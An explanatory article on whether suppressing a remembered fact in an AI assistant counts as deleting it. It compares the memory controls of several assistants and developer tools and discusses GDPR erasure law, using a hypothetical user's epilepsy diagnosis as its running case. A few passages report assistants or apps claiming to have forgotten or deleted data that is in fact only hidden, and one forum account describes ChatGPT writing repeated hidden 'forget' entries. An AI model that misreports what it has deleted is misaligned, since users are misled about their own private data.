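# Whether suppressing a remembered fact in an AI assistant counts as deleting it

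## What an assistant remembers and what "forget" can mean

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. It is built around a large language model, a mathematical function that turns one text into another using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Many assistants now keep facts about their users from one conversation to the next, which their makers call memory. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that OpenAI's ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Anthropic's Claude Code takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback.

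A user who regrets telling an assistant something can usually ask it to forget. The system may then remove the fact from storage, or it may keep the fact and only stop the assistant from using or mentioning it, which is suppression. Researchers do not always separate the two. *Deep Research*, a survey of AI research assistants by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), defines forgetting as the "selective removal or suppression" of memory content, so a fact can count as forgotten while it is still stored.

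A hypothetical user, Ana, tells an assistant on 2 March that she has epilepsy. In April she has it plan a driving holiday around the condition. On 1 June she asks it to forget the diagnosis.

### How a fact gets from one chat into another

Ana's message of 2 March almost certainly doesn't change the model. Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that chatting almost never changes a model's weights. Even within one conversation, the application typically sends the model the earlier messages, or a summary of them, along with each new one. The text the model receives is called the prompt. Keeping information after the chat ends therefore requires a store outside the model, and software that writes to the store and later copies the relevant parts into a prompt.

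Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) express this loop in two equations in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*. Their paper introduces BEMULA, a benchmark of long conversations in which users ask an agent (a language model plus the software around it) to forget things.

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(u_t,\; W_t,\; R(M_t, u_t))$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathrm{WRITE}(M_t,\; W_t,\; u_t,\; a_t)$$

The letter $t$ numbers the turns, where a turn is one message and its answer. In April, Ana opens a new chat and types, "Plan me a week's drive along the coast that suits my condition." That message is $u_t$. The working context $W_t$ holds the recent turns of the current session, and it is empty because she has just opened the chat. The persistent memory $M_t$ holds everything the memory system has kept from earlier sessions. Retrieval, $R$, takes the memory and the new message and returns the entries that seem relevant, here a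 note that the user has epilepsy, which Ana hasn't mentioned in this chat. The model, $\pi_\theta$, receives the message, the working context and the retrieved entries, and produces the answer $a_t$, a plan with short stages and no night driving.

In the second equation, WRITE takes the old memory, the working context, the message and the answer, and produces the memory for the next turn, $M_{t+1}$. This memory can now include the holiday plan, perhaps with a new note that the user avoids driving after dark. The diagnosis has then influenced a new record that doesn't mention it.

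The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights. It has no $t$ because the weights, unlike the memory, don't change from turn to turn. This is what Xie and colleagues mean by a frozen model. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants with lasting memory, describes exceptions in research, where systems adjust a small add-on set of weights while in use.

An assistant can retrieve remembered facts without searching for them. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT to put his dog in a pelican costume, and it added an unrequested sign for Half Moon Bay, his home town. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, first guessed that the system had searched his old chats, but then learned from an investigation by Johann Rehberger that it apparently kept a detailed summary of them and inserted it at the start of every new chat.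 With a design like that, the model is told about Ana's epilepsy even when she asks for a birthday poem.

Ana's request of 1 June enters the loop as another $u_t$. The equations don't distinguish it from other messages, so WRITE has to recognise it as an order to delete, and in some systems WRITE cannot. Xie and colleagues describe a simple retrieval system that has no way to delete memories and stores the request like any other message. If Ana wrote "please forget that I have epilepsy", such a system now holds another record of her diagnosis.

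### Where the diagnosis sits by 1 June

The equations treat memory as a single object, but in a working product the fact can end up in many places, some of which retrieval never reads. A given product may not have all of these places.

| Place | What the system keeps there | What it may hold of Ana's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Chat log | Messages and answers in full | Her message of 2 March, the April plan, the request of 1 June |
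| Saved memory | Short notes about the user, separate from the chats | "User has epilepsy" |
| Memory summary | A text that the system writes from many chats and keeps updating | "Plans travel around a seizure condition" |
| Embeddings | Lists of numbers that represent the meaning of stored texts | One list each for the message, the note and the plan |
| Caches | Temporary copies, for speed | The April prompt, with the note in it |
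| Logs | Records of what the system did, for debugging and security | The note that retrieval returned in April |
| Backups | Copies of whole stores as they stood on some date | All the stored texts above, as of late May |
| Connected apps | The user's email, calendar and files | A neurologist's appointment, the plan she mailed to a friend |
| Weights of a later model | What that model learned in training, if the company trains on chats | Possibly a trace, at no identifiable spot |

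Deleting one of these copies does not necessarily delete the others. OpenAI warns in its help page *Memory in ChatGPT* that deleting a chat does not automatically delete a saved memory made from it, and that deleting the saved memory does not remove the mentions in past chats. OpenAI also tells users that disconnecting an app does not delete existing chats, saved files or the memory summary, and that deleting a chat or a memory does not disconnect the app.

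An embedding is a list of numbers computed from a text. To find stored texts with a similar meaning to a new message, the system computes an embedding for each and compares them. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses cosine similarity, which treats two embeddings as arrows and measures how nearly they point the same way. The embedding is separate from the text, so software can change one and leave the other. One of the deletion methods that Chen and colleagues tested scrubs the original text without recomputing its embedding. In Ana's case, this method would remove a sentence about epilepsy but leave the numbers computed from it in the index.

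Designers build caches, logs and backups for speed and reliability, seldom with deletion in mind. Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) point out in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* that many such subsystems have no built-in way to delete one particular item. Deletion can also leave a new trace in a log. For example, OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

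A chat can reach an ordinary assistant's weights only through training, which produces a later model, not the one Ana talked to. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the user has the relevant setting on. A fact in the weights has no row that an engineer could delete. Ding and colleagues note that weights also have no equivalent of a tombstone, the marker a database uses to record that an entry has been deleted.

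The holiday plan's "no night driving" does not name epilepsy, and many people with poor eyesight would want the same. It suggests epilepsy more strongly when read with a neurologist's appointment and a daily reminder to take tablets. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built 456 secrets into long invented conversations, surrounding each with ordinary records, such as bookings and dinners, that never state it. A language model recovered none of the secrets when given the single most telling record for each, but 96 to 99 per cent when given the records in combination. The secrets were designed to be recoverable in this way, so the figures do not show how often secrets can be recovered from real chats, but they do show that a fact can survive in a set of records after every sentence that states it has been removed. A derived copy is anything made from the fact that still carries it,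 such as a summary, an embedding or the holiday plan.

### Four things a request to forget can do

On 1 June the system confirms that it has forgotten. That message could refer to any one of four outcomes, listed here from the weakest to the strongest.

1. The system instructs the model not to mention the fact. The note stays in memory, retrieval may go on putting it into the prompt, and the prompt now also contains a line such as "do not bring up the user's epilepsy". This is instruction-based suppression, and it works only as long as the model complies, in every answer. The line has to identify what the model should leave out, so it may itself be another copy of the diagnosis. And not mentioning is less than not using: the next holiday plan may still avoid night driving, without a word about why. Some set-ups allow nothing better. Xie and colleagues tested one with no separate memory, in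 which the whole history sits in the prompt, and there the model can only follow the request as an instruction.

2. The system hides the record from search. It marks the note as deleted, and $R$ skips it from then on, but the content remains in the database. Engineers call this soft or logical deletion. It is stronger than an instruction because the model cannot repeat a note it never receives. Shi and colleagues give the example of Zep, a memory system that stamps an outdated entry with the time at which it stopped being valid and so retires it without deleting it. Whoever runs the database can still read the entry, and can usually bring it back by removing the mark. A looser variant lowers the rank of old memories so that they fade. Ding and colleagues object that a faded record is still there and that the right query will still find it.

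3. The system removes the record. The note "User has epilepsy" leaves the store, as it does when the memory software Mem0 carries out its DELETE command. Whether its bytes also leave the disk at that moment is a further matter. The message of 2 March, the summary and the April plan are other records, and they remain. They can also undo the removal, since a system that writes notes from chats may read the old chat again and write the same note. OpenAI acknowledges something close to this: a user who turns memory off and later on again may find that ChatGPT has created new remembered information from the chats still in the history.

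4. The system removes the record and everything derived from it, and nobody can read any of it back. This outcome has to reach every place in the table that holds some form of the diagnosis, including records that give it away only in combination. It also requires that the content can no longer be recovered from the storage medium, which is more than taking an entry out of an index.

Database researchers drew up a similar scale before assistants had much of a memory. *Data-CASE* (Chakraborty, Elvy and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of erasing data, from weakest to strongest. Reversibly inaccessible data are out of the user's reach, but the company can still read them. Deleted data are physically gone, along with all copies. Strong deletion also removes dependent data in which the person is identifiable, and permanent deletion adds special treatment of the drive. The first level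 corresponds to hiding a record from search. The second already requires more than removing Ana's note, because it covers every copy. None of the levels covers an instruction not to mention something, because a conventional database either returns a record or doesn't. That option came with language models, which can be given a record and told not to mention it.

Sun and colleagues treat what they call the depth of deletion as an open design choice, ranging from forgetting at the level of the service to removal from all memory and storage, down to the hardware. Research on assistants has so far stayed mostly near the service level. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues sorted by topic, 269 deal with retrieving memories and 66 with forgetting them. They summarize deletion in the forgetting work as "a retrieval edit, not an erasure".

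Whether a deleted chat still exists can also depend on when someone checks. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a chat disappears from the account view as soon as the user deletes it, and the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for chats it has already separated from the account and for security or legal obligations. If Ana's assistant followed that schedule, an auditor might find her message of 2 March hidden but intact on 2 June and gone in July.

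Ana can't tell which of the four outcomes occurred, because when she asks what the assistant knows about her health, it says it knows nothing, whether the model is following an instruction or has no information left to repeat. In the two weakest outcomes, the note "User has epilepsy" is still stored in full. Can either of those ever count as deletion? And if the record must be deleted, how much of what the system made from it must be deleted too?

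## Finding out what a "forget" control does

Ana can't tell from the assistant's answers which outcome she got, but the company's documentation often explains it. She can check what the control does and what it applies to. It may delete information, stop the assistant from using it or only make the assistant mention it less often, and it may apply to a note, a summary, a chat or an email. Delays and exceptions usually appear further down the page.

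### What ChatGPT's controls do

ChatGPT's memory summary can include an option called "Don't mention this again". According to OpenAI, the option reduces future references to the information but does not delete the original source. If Ana selects it for her epilepsy, her message of 2 March remains, and ChatGPT may still mention the condition. A typed request not to use some information has the same limits. It changes personalization but leaves the underlying chat, file or email unchanged.

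OpenAI doesn't explain how the option works. The software could add a line to the prompt telling the model not to mention the note, or filter the note out before the model receives it. Either method might only "reduce" references, because a filter could miss some rewordings. So the option produces one of the two weakest outcomes, an instruction or a hidden record, and Ana can't tell which. The difference hardly matters for her purposes, because the source remains either way.

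Deleting a saved memory does more: it removes one record, the note, but leaves the temporary log and the chats that mention the fact.

"Delete and turn off memory" deletes only the remembered information shown in the summary, even though it sounds like the strongest control. The control also leaves past chats in place. OpenAI warns that the summary can omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or derived from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to those omitted details.

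Some accounts also have a switch called "Reference chat history". When a user turns it off, OpenAI schedules whatever ChatGPT had remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. Saved memories and the chats themselves stay. If ChatGPT had a saved note of Ana's epilepsy and had also derived a line about seizure-safe travel from her chats, turning off the switch would remove only the line about travel.

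OpenAI tells users who want to remove information fully to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information, then remove it from everywhere else it appears: the summary, other saved memories, regular and archived chats, files in the account's Library and connected apps. Ana would have to delete the note, the chat of 2 March, the April chat with the holiday plan and the chat of 1 June, in which she named the diagnosis while asking ChatGPT to forget it. She would then have to correct the summary, look for a saved copy of the plan, and either delete the neurologist's appointment from her calendar or disconnect the calendar. ChatGPT can list sources below an answer, which helps a little with the search, but OpenAI says this list may not show every factor either.

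One use of Ana's data is outside all these controls. Turning off memory does not disable what OpenAI describes as limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations, which it treats as separate from personalization. So if a control changes only personalization, at least one other part of the system may still read what she wrote.

### Switching memory off

An "off" switch can delete what the assistant remembers or merely stop the assistant from using it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of Microsoft's assistant, has one switch of each kind, and they look alike on the settings page. Microsoft says Copilot keeps its memories in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox. Turning off "Saved memories" stops Copilot from using them but doesn't delete them. Turning off "Chat history" deletes, after 30 days, all the details Copilot inferred from past chats.

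An update can also change what a switch does. In the older version of the consumer Copilot app, Microsoft told users that Copilot would forget its memories of their conversations if they turned off personalization and memory. In the version available since 18 August 2026, turning off saved memories does not delete the existing ones, and Microsoft directs users to a separate "Delete all memories" button.

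Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two options for users who switch off memory in Claude, its AI assistant. "Pause" keeps the existing memories but stops Claude from using them, and "Reset" permanently deletes all of them, including those that belong to projects.

According to an earlier version of the same help page, Anthropic would immediately delete every member's entries when the owner of an organisation's account turned memory off. Under the current version, the entries stay, and Claude can use them again if the owner turns memory back on. Until then, members can't view or delete their entries in the settings. If Ana had saved her diagnosis in such an account and her employer turned memory off, the note would remain in storage and she would lose her means of deleting it.

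Google's Gemini has a similar dependency. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports that Google requires both Memory and a setting called Keep Activity to be on for the page where users review their memories to work. With both assistants, the safe order is to delete memories before switching memory off.

### Deleting the memory, the chat or the source

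Claude's memory took its present form on 25 August 2026, the date of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes it as short files, one per topic, which users can read, edit or delete. Claude does not save health topics by default, so Ana's diagnosis would be in memory only if she had turned on a setting for sensitive topics. Her message would still be in the chat history, which Claude can search on paid plans.

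If she turned that setting off again, Claude would remove the sensitive items it had already saved, according to the general part of Anthropic's help page. In the part for organisations, Anthropic mentions only that turning it off stops Claude from saving new ones. Someone with a work account may want to check the list of topics to see whether the old items are still there.

The redesign also changed what happens to memory when a user deletes a chat. The older memory was a summary that Claude rewrote every 24 hours, so a deleted chat dropped out of it within a day. Memory entries now remain after the chat they came from is deleted, so deleting the chat and waiting a day no longer removes the information from memory.

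Microsoft 365 Copilot falls between the two designs. Microsoft says that if a user deletes every chat in which a piece of information was shared or mentioned, all traces of it disappear within seven days from the details inferred from chat history. Ana would have to delete the chat containing the April plan as well as the one containing the message of 2 March. A saved memory made from one of those chats stays until she deletes it separately.

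Connected apps can hold another copy of the information, which no memory control reaches. In instructions that predate the new memory summary, Google tells Gemini users to delete all chats with the information and disconnect the app that contains it. If Ana did only one of these, Gemini could still find the neurologist's appointment in an old chat or in her calendar. She could delete the appointment from her calendar, but Google warns that Gemini may take days to reflect the change.

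Gemini's memory summary, which Google began to roll out in November 2026, sorts memories into categories such as work and relationships. Users can edit or remove entries and view a history of changes. According to TecStudio's *Gemini agora mostra tudo que lembra sobre você e deixa editar* (2026), the history records when each piece of information was added or modified. If the history also kept the earlier wording, it would contain another copy of a removed fact. ChatGPT's saved memories have a version history on some plans, which raises the same question.

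### Asking in words

Typed requests are the hardest to classify, because the same sentence can lead the software to delete an entry, edit it or write a new one. Anthropic says that users can tell Claude in a chat what to remember, change or forget, and that the update applies to the next conversation, but it doesn't specify what the update consists of. Claude might delete the topic file, rewrite it without the diagnosis, or add a line saying that the topic is off limits. An unofficial handbook, *The Complete Guide to Claude’s memory_user_edits*, describes memory edits as notes that are always shown to the model, some of which set constraints. An exclusion stored that way would be an instruction, but the handbook is weak evidence for how Claude handles a request to forget today. Ana can check by opening the topic list after making the request. If she finds a new line about not discussing epilepsy,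 Claude has stored an instruction.

A journalist's test of Gemini suggests what such a request can leave behind. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, typed "Remove the fact that I have two cats" into the box below the memory summary. Afterwards Gemini could no longer say how many cats she had, but it remembered that she had made a change regarding cats. The test doesn't show whether that knowledge came from the change history, a record of the command, a stored instruction or something else. What remained was harmless in this case, because the subject of cats reveals little. But when the subject is itself the secret, as with epilepsy, an assistant that remembers "the user removed something about epilepsy" has kept nearly all of what Ana wanted gone.

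A ChatGPT user described a worse case in an undated thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Hidden "forget" type memories that cannot be removed*. The user had tired of a nickname and asked ChatGPT to use new ones. ChatGPT saved the new nicknames, and apparently also a hidden entry that read "Forget that the user likes being called", followed by the old nickname. When the user asked ChatGPT to remove that entry, it added an instruction to forget the instruction to forget, quoting the nickname again. After several more attempts, ChatGPT reported about seven such entries. OpenAI's support staff replied to the user that the repeated entries could be interfering with other memories, promised to flag the problem to the technical team, and suggested reminding ChatGPT of the preferred nickname at the start of each chat.

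This is one person's account, and the user learned of the hidden entries largely by asking ChatGPT, whose descriptions of its own memory can be wrong. The support staff accepted the description without explaining the mechanism. OpenAI has also redesigned the feature since the period the user describes. Still, one would expect the reported behaviour from a system that can add notes but can't find or delete the right one.

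### Tools for developers

Many assistants run on third-party memory software, where a setting the user never sees often determines whether a fact is hidden or deleted. A company could connect a "Forget" button to Mem0's DELETE command, which removes a note, or to Zep's marking, which only hides one.

SurrealDB's *Forgetting memories*, a manual page for a memory store that developers build into agents, distinguishes suppression from deletion most clearly. By default, "forget" retires memories without erasing them. The developer's program sends a description such as "anything about my old job", and the software marks the entries and conversation passages closest in meaning as expired. They no longer appear in searches or chats, even when a query asks what the store contained at an earlier date, but they stay in storage so that the developer can audit what was retired and when. To erase them,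 the program must add the setting `purge: true`, which also removes earlier versions of the facts and the linked passages. SurrealDB recommends the default when an agent "should stop mentioning something" and the purge when a user requests erasure.

Each call to this store's forget command expires only a limited number of the closest matches, so a broad description may take several calls. For Ana, a search for "epilepsy" would probably find the note but might miss "avoids driving after dark". SurrealDB reduces that risk by recording which facts its software used to build each summary and applying the forget command to those summaries as well.

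The label in the command's reply can also mislead. A developer can do a dry run, which counts the matching entries without changing anything, but in SurrealDB's example the reply to a dry run is `"deleted": 3`. The default command, which only hides entries, is also documented as returning a count. An app that repeated the software's label and told its user "3 items deleted" would be misinforming them.

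SurrealDB also distinguishes forgetting from correcting. When a newer value replaces an old one, queries about the past can still return the old value. If Ana told an assistant built on SurrealDB that her diagnosis had been a mistake, the database would keep the original diagnosis as something once believed.

The table shows what the main controls do to each place. "Sources" are the chats, files and connected apps where the assistant learned the fact. A dash means the documentation doesn't specify the effect.

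| Control | Remembered information | Sources | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: "Don't mention this again" | – | Kept | Instruction or hidden record |
| ChatGPT: delete a saved memory | Note deleted, log for up to 30 days | Kept | Record removed |
| ChatGPT: delete a chat | Saved memory may stay | That chat deleted | Record removed |
| ChatGPT: "Delete and turn off memory" | What the summary shows is deleted | Chats kept | Records removed |
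| ChatGPT: turn off "Reference chat history" | Details from chats deleted within 30 days, saved memories kept | Chats kept | Some records removed |
| Claude: delete a topic | Topic deleted | – | Record removed |
| Claude: delete a chat | Kept | That chat deleted | Record removed |
| Claude: pause memory | Kept, unused | – | Hidden |
| Claude: reset memory | All deleted | – | Records removed |
| Claude: "forget" typed in a chat | Changed in an unspecified way | – | Unclear |
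| Gemini: remove an item from the memory summary | Gone from the summary | – | Hidden or removed |
| Gemini: disconnect an app | – | Old chats kept, access to the app ends | Hidden in part |
| Copilot (consumer): delete a saved memory | Deleted | Chats need separate deletion | Record removed |
| Copilot (consumer): turn off saved memories | Kept | – | Nothing deleted |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot: turn off saved memories | Kept, unused | – | Hidden |
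| Microsoft 365 Copilot: turn off chat history | Inferred details deleted after 30 days | – | Some records removed |
| Mem0: DELETE | Note deleted | – | Record removed |
| Zep: mark a fact as invalid | Kept, marked | – | Hidden |
| SurrealDB: forget | Kept, marked as expired | Matched passages hidden | Hidden |
| SurrealDB: forget with purge | Deleted, with its history and the summaries built from it | Linked passages deleted | Records and some derived copies removed |

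No single control in a consumer product covers both the remembered information and all its sources. SurrealDB's purge comes closest to the strongest outcome, but only within its own store, because SurrealDB keeps traces of the agent's past retrievals and responses under a separate retention schedule.

### How suppression by instruction works

Sample code from Weaviate, which makes a database for searching by meaning, shows a common way to supply a model with memories. For each new message, the program searches the memory store and pastes up to five relevant entries as a list into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation. Suppose that Ana's assistant works this way and responds to her request of 1 June with an instruction.

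1. The software writes a new entry: "Do not mention the user's epilepsy." The note "User has epilepsy" stays.
2. In July Ana asks for a weekend trip by car. The search returns the entries closest to her message, perhaps the diagnosis, the habit of not driving after dark, and the instruction.
3. The program pastes all three into the system prompt.
4. The model computes its answer from the whole prompt. The diagnosis is part of the input like any other text, and the instruction only makes the model less likely to write about it.
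5. With Ana's next message the process starts again, and the model has to comply again.

The software never removes the diagnosis. The search, which runs before the model is involved, also returns only five entries, so a question about driving could bring up the diagnosis without the instruction. The developer can prevent this by putting the instruction into every prompt. But then the model receives the word "epilepsy" even when Ana asks for a birthday poem, when the search would probably have returned nothing about her health.

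A reader of the store learns more from an instruction that names Ana's diagnosis than from the original note, because the instruction also shows that she wanted the diagnosis kept quiet. A vaguer instruction, such as "do not mention the user's health", reveals less but would also silence a warning about her nut allergy. The developer could leave out the diagnosis by referring to the entry by number, as in "ignore entry 17", but software that has the number can withhold the entry, which hides it more effectively. Neither ignoring the entry nor withholding it covers the same fact stated in other words elsewhere. SurrealDB's engineers saw the same difficulty in their audit log, which records that someone issued a forget command but never stores the command's text, because that text describes what the person wanted forgotten.

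An instruction's effect also depends on the rest of the system staying the same. When the company replaces the model, the new one may follow the same instruction more or less strictly, so failure rates measured on the old model don't carry over.

The memory summary can also change. OpenAI describes its newer memory as a summary that ChatGPT continually updates, so each update has to preserve the exclusion even though the underlying chats still contain the diagnosis. Moving to a new memory system is riskier. When Anthropic moved its users to the topic files, it offered an export of the old memory until 9 September 2026 to anyone who thought Claude had forgotten something. Users have to restate any preference lost in such a move, and may discover a lost exclusion when the assistant mentions the subject.

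Finally, people or systems other than the assistant may read the stored memories. An instruction to a language model does not bind an advertising system, a search tool or an administrator. Microsoft says consumer Copilot might use chat history and saved memories to personalise advertisements unless the user turns that off. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, an organisation's administrators can search and export their users' memories. Anthropic lets users export Claude's memory to other assistants. Another company's model would then receive the diagnosis, but might not treat the line beside it as an instruction.

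### Why offer suppression at all

Many people who tell an assistant to drop a subject do not want to lose anything, so deletion would serve them badly. Someone whose dog has died may want ChatGPT to stop suggesting dog-friendly hotels but still want to keep the chats about the dog. Ana might be about to share her screen with colleagues and want the assistant not to mention epilepsy that afternoon, but still want to keep the chat where she worked out questions for her neurologist.

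Suppression can take effect with the next answer, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft say some deletions can take up to 30 days. It is also reversible, which helps if the software misinterprets a request. For example, a request to forget "my old job" could match an entry the user still needs. SurrealDB offers its rehearsal for this reason, and Gemini may ask a follow-up question if a request is ambiguous. Even with these safeguards, mistakenly hiding an entry is much less harmful than mistakenly erasing it.

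Often the source isn't the assistant's to delete. If ChatGPT learned of the epilepsy from an email in a connected account, deleting the source would mean deleting that email from Ana's account. She may still need it to get to her appointment, even if she doesn't want the assistant to bring the appointment up.

A standing exclusion can stop an assistant from saving a fact again, which deletion can't do. SurrealDB warns that the software may save a forgotten fact again if a later conversation mentions it, and advises developers who want a topic to stay gone to add controls that block it. Deleting Ana's note would not stop the assistant from writing a new one the next time she mentioned her tablets. An exclusion might, but it would require keeping some record of what to exclude.

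These are good reasons to offer suppression alongside deletion, under a name that describes it, such as "Don't mention this again." "Forget" is unsuitable because OpenAI uses it for deleting a saved memory, SurrealDB uses it by default for hiding one, and the forum user's ChatGPT apparently responded to it by writing the old nickname down again. When Ana used the word on 1 June, she meant that the diagnosis should be gone.

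## Deciding what the law requires and what may be kept

Whether the company has to delete the diagnosis depends partly on where Ana lives. In the European Union, the relevant law is the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed. Here, the controller is the company behind the assistant.

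### When Ana has a right to erasure

Article 17 obliges a controller to erase personal data "without undue delay" when at least one of six grounds applies:

1. The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them.
2. The person withdraws the consent on which the processing rests, and no other legal ground supports it.
3. The person objects to the processing, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue. An objection to direct marketing always succeeds.
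4. The controller processed the data unlawfully.
5. EU or national law requires the erasure.
6. The controller collected the data when offering an online service to a child.

Ana's best ground for deletion is probably that she has withdrawn consent. A diagnosis is health data, which a company may process only under specific conditions, and the most likely condition for a memory feature is her explicit consent. She withdraws that consent when she asks the assistant to forget her epilepsy. If the company relies on a different condition, she can argue that it no longer needs the data, because a note kept only to personalise her answers has no purpose once she has asked the assistant to stop using it.

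Her message of 2 March is a harder case. The company keeps the chat log so that she can reread her conversations, and that purpose can still apply after the note is deleted, unless her request covers the chat too.

Article 17 also has exceptions, which let a controller keep data to the extent that it needs them for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for archiving, research or statistics, or for legal claims. This limit means that a company that needs the April plan for a lawsuit can't keep the memory note for that reason alone. In 2025, 32 supervisory authorities investigated how organisations handle erasure, and 764 controllers answered their questions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings these authorities together, reported in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) that some controllers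 applied exceptions automatically, without assessing the individual request.

### Why hiding a record looks like restriction, not erasure

The GDPR doesn't define erasure, but Article 4(3) defines restriction of processing as marking stored personal data with the aim of limiting their processing in the future. This definition is also a fair description of soft deletion.

The argument against counting suppression as erasure draws on several provisions of the GDPR. The Regulation lists storage as a form of processing, so a company that hides a remembered fact but still stores it is still processing it. Article 18 lets a person demand restriction in certain cases, including when they oppose erasure and request "the restriction of their use instead". The word "instead" would make little sense if restriction were a way of erasing. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Regulation,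 list "making the selected personal data unavailable to users" as a method of restriction, but describe the right to erasure as a right to have data "erased and no longer processed".

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) also offers some support, though it is thin. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. The judges remarked that a candidate might later have a right to have his answers "erased, that is to say, destroyed". But they were deciding a different question, whether an exam script is personal data, and they were applying the directive that preceded the GDPR. The GDPR itself lists "erasure or destruction" among the forms of processing, as if the two could differ. That wording may let a controller anonymise data, so that nobody can connect them with a person, and keep the rest, but it's hard to see how it would allow a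 readable note to stay in Ana's account.

Suppressing a fact by instruction doesn't even count as restricting it. According to the recitals, an automated system should use technical means to ensure that restricted data "are not subject to further processing operations". Every prompt that names the diagnosis to forbid mentioning it is a further processing operation, so the company may process the diagnosis more often after Ana's request than before.

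### The reply that effects are what count

A defender of suppression can answer that data protection law exists to protect people, so a measure that has the same effect on the person as erasure should count as erasure. Commentators do judge erasure by its result. gdpr-info.eu's *Right to be Forgotten* points out that the law prescribes no method, and says the deciding factor is whether anyone can still discern the data without disproportionate effort. PANELFIT's *Right to Erasure (‘Right to be forgotten’)* describes erasure as preventing the controller and everyone else from accessing the data again, although it cites a view that data can count as erased even if special software could theoretically recover it.

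Neither test helps the defender with Ana's note, because both cover access by the controller, and an administrator can read a soft-deleted record with one query. The defender therefore needs examples where Article 17 applied and the data stayed, and there are two good ones.

The first is search-engine delisting. A person can ask a search engine to stop showing a page in results for their name. As the EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026) explains, the page stays online, and the same search engine may still show it to someone who searches with other words. The data also stay in the search engine's index and cache, according to MSSP Alert's summary of the EDPB's guidelines. Yet people obtain delisting under the right to erasure in Article 17. If a search engine can satisfy that right while its index still holds the page, perhaps an assistant can do so while its database still holds the note.

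The comparison fails because the two cases differ in who holds the original and who has an interest in it. A search engine usually links to a page that somebody else published, and the public may have a right to find that page. The person objects to the connection between their name and the page, which delisting removes. Ana's company holds the original itself, and the public has no claim to her diagnosis. Even search engines must sometimes erase data from their index and cache, for example if they stop following a website's instructions about what to index.

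The second example is closer, because the company kept the record in its own database. In the CJEU's *Proximus NV v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2022), a telephone subscriber asked Proximus, a Belgian directory provider, to leave his contact details out of its directories and those of others. Proximus kept his record but changed its code from NNNNN, for subscribers who may appear, to XXXXX, for those who must stay confidential. It later argued that Article 17 didn't apply and that he had at most asked for a correction. The CJEU held that his request could still count as a request for erasure, and it called the code change a technical or organisational measure for responding to that request.

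On a generous reading, changing a flag can satisfy Article 17, but the CJEU decided what kind of request the subscriber had made, not that changing the code erased his record from the database. He had asked only to be left out of the directories, and Proximus needed some record of him to keep him out of the next edition.

The judgment does support one fair argument for Ana's company, that a person can ask for data to be erased from one use without having it erased from all of them. The subscriber's details were removed from the directory but stayed in the database behind it. Similarly, Ana might remove the diagnosis from memory and keep the chat of 2 March to reread. This would justify leaving the message in her chat history, but not keeping a hidden note in the memory store, where it is no longer useful to her.

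Scholars have asked the same question about facts that a model learned in training, which are much harder to remove than a row in a database. *Forget Me Not?*, by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, finds that suppressing a model's outputs takes relatively few resources but is often too imprecise to meet strict standards such as Article 17. A company that stores the remembered fact in a note it can delete has less excuse for relying on suppression.

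In its 2026 report, the EDPB warns that some controllers closed a user's account but kept the data in their internal systems, believing they had complied with an erasure request. Others masked part of the data. Neither practice meets the GDPR's requirements for deletion. The EDPB does see a use for restriction while a controller is still deciding whether to grant a request. Hiding Ana's note on 1 June would be a sensible first step if deletion followed.

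### Whether "forget that" is a legal request

Ana cited no law when she typed her request into a chat, but she shouldn't need to. The subscriber in *Proximus* only asked the company not to include his details, and the CJEU accepted that this could be a request for erasure.

It is less certain which channels people can use to make a request. Article 12 requires controllers to make it easy for people to exercise their rights. In a report on access requests (requests for a copy of one's data), the EDPB (2025) advised controllers to train employees to recognise a request whatever channel it arrives through. However, Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on the right of access* quotes a draft under which a controller may ignore requests sent through a channel "clearly not intended to receive requests" about data rights, if it offers a suitable one. This applies only where the person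 couldn't reasonably expect the channel to be the right one.

Those documents concern access, but Article 12 also governs erasure. If a company tells users they can ask its assistant to forget something, they have good reason to think the chat is a suitable channel, so Ana's request is probably valid for the assistant's memory. It's less clearly valid for the chat log if the company has told her to delete chats elsewhere. She can settle the matter by repeating the request through the company's privacy form, naming the memory, the chats and any copies. She is logged in, so the company will rarely have grounds to doubt who she is.

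If the request is valid, the company has until 1 July, one month after receiving it, to tell her what it has done. It can take up to two more months if the complexity or number of requests makes that necessary, but it must tell her about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. If it refuses the request, it must explain why within that same month and tell her that she can complain to a supervisory authority or go to court.

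These are deadlines for informing her. The erasure itself is due "without undue delay", so a company that can delete a note in a second shouldn't keep it until the end of June just because the month hasn't run out. If the assistant replies "I've forgotten that" while the note stays in the database, the company has neither erased the note nor given her a refusal she can challenge.

### If she only wanted silence

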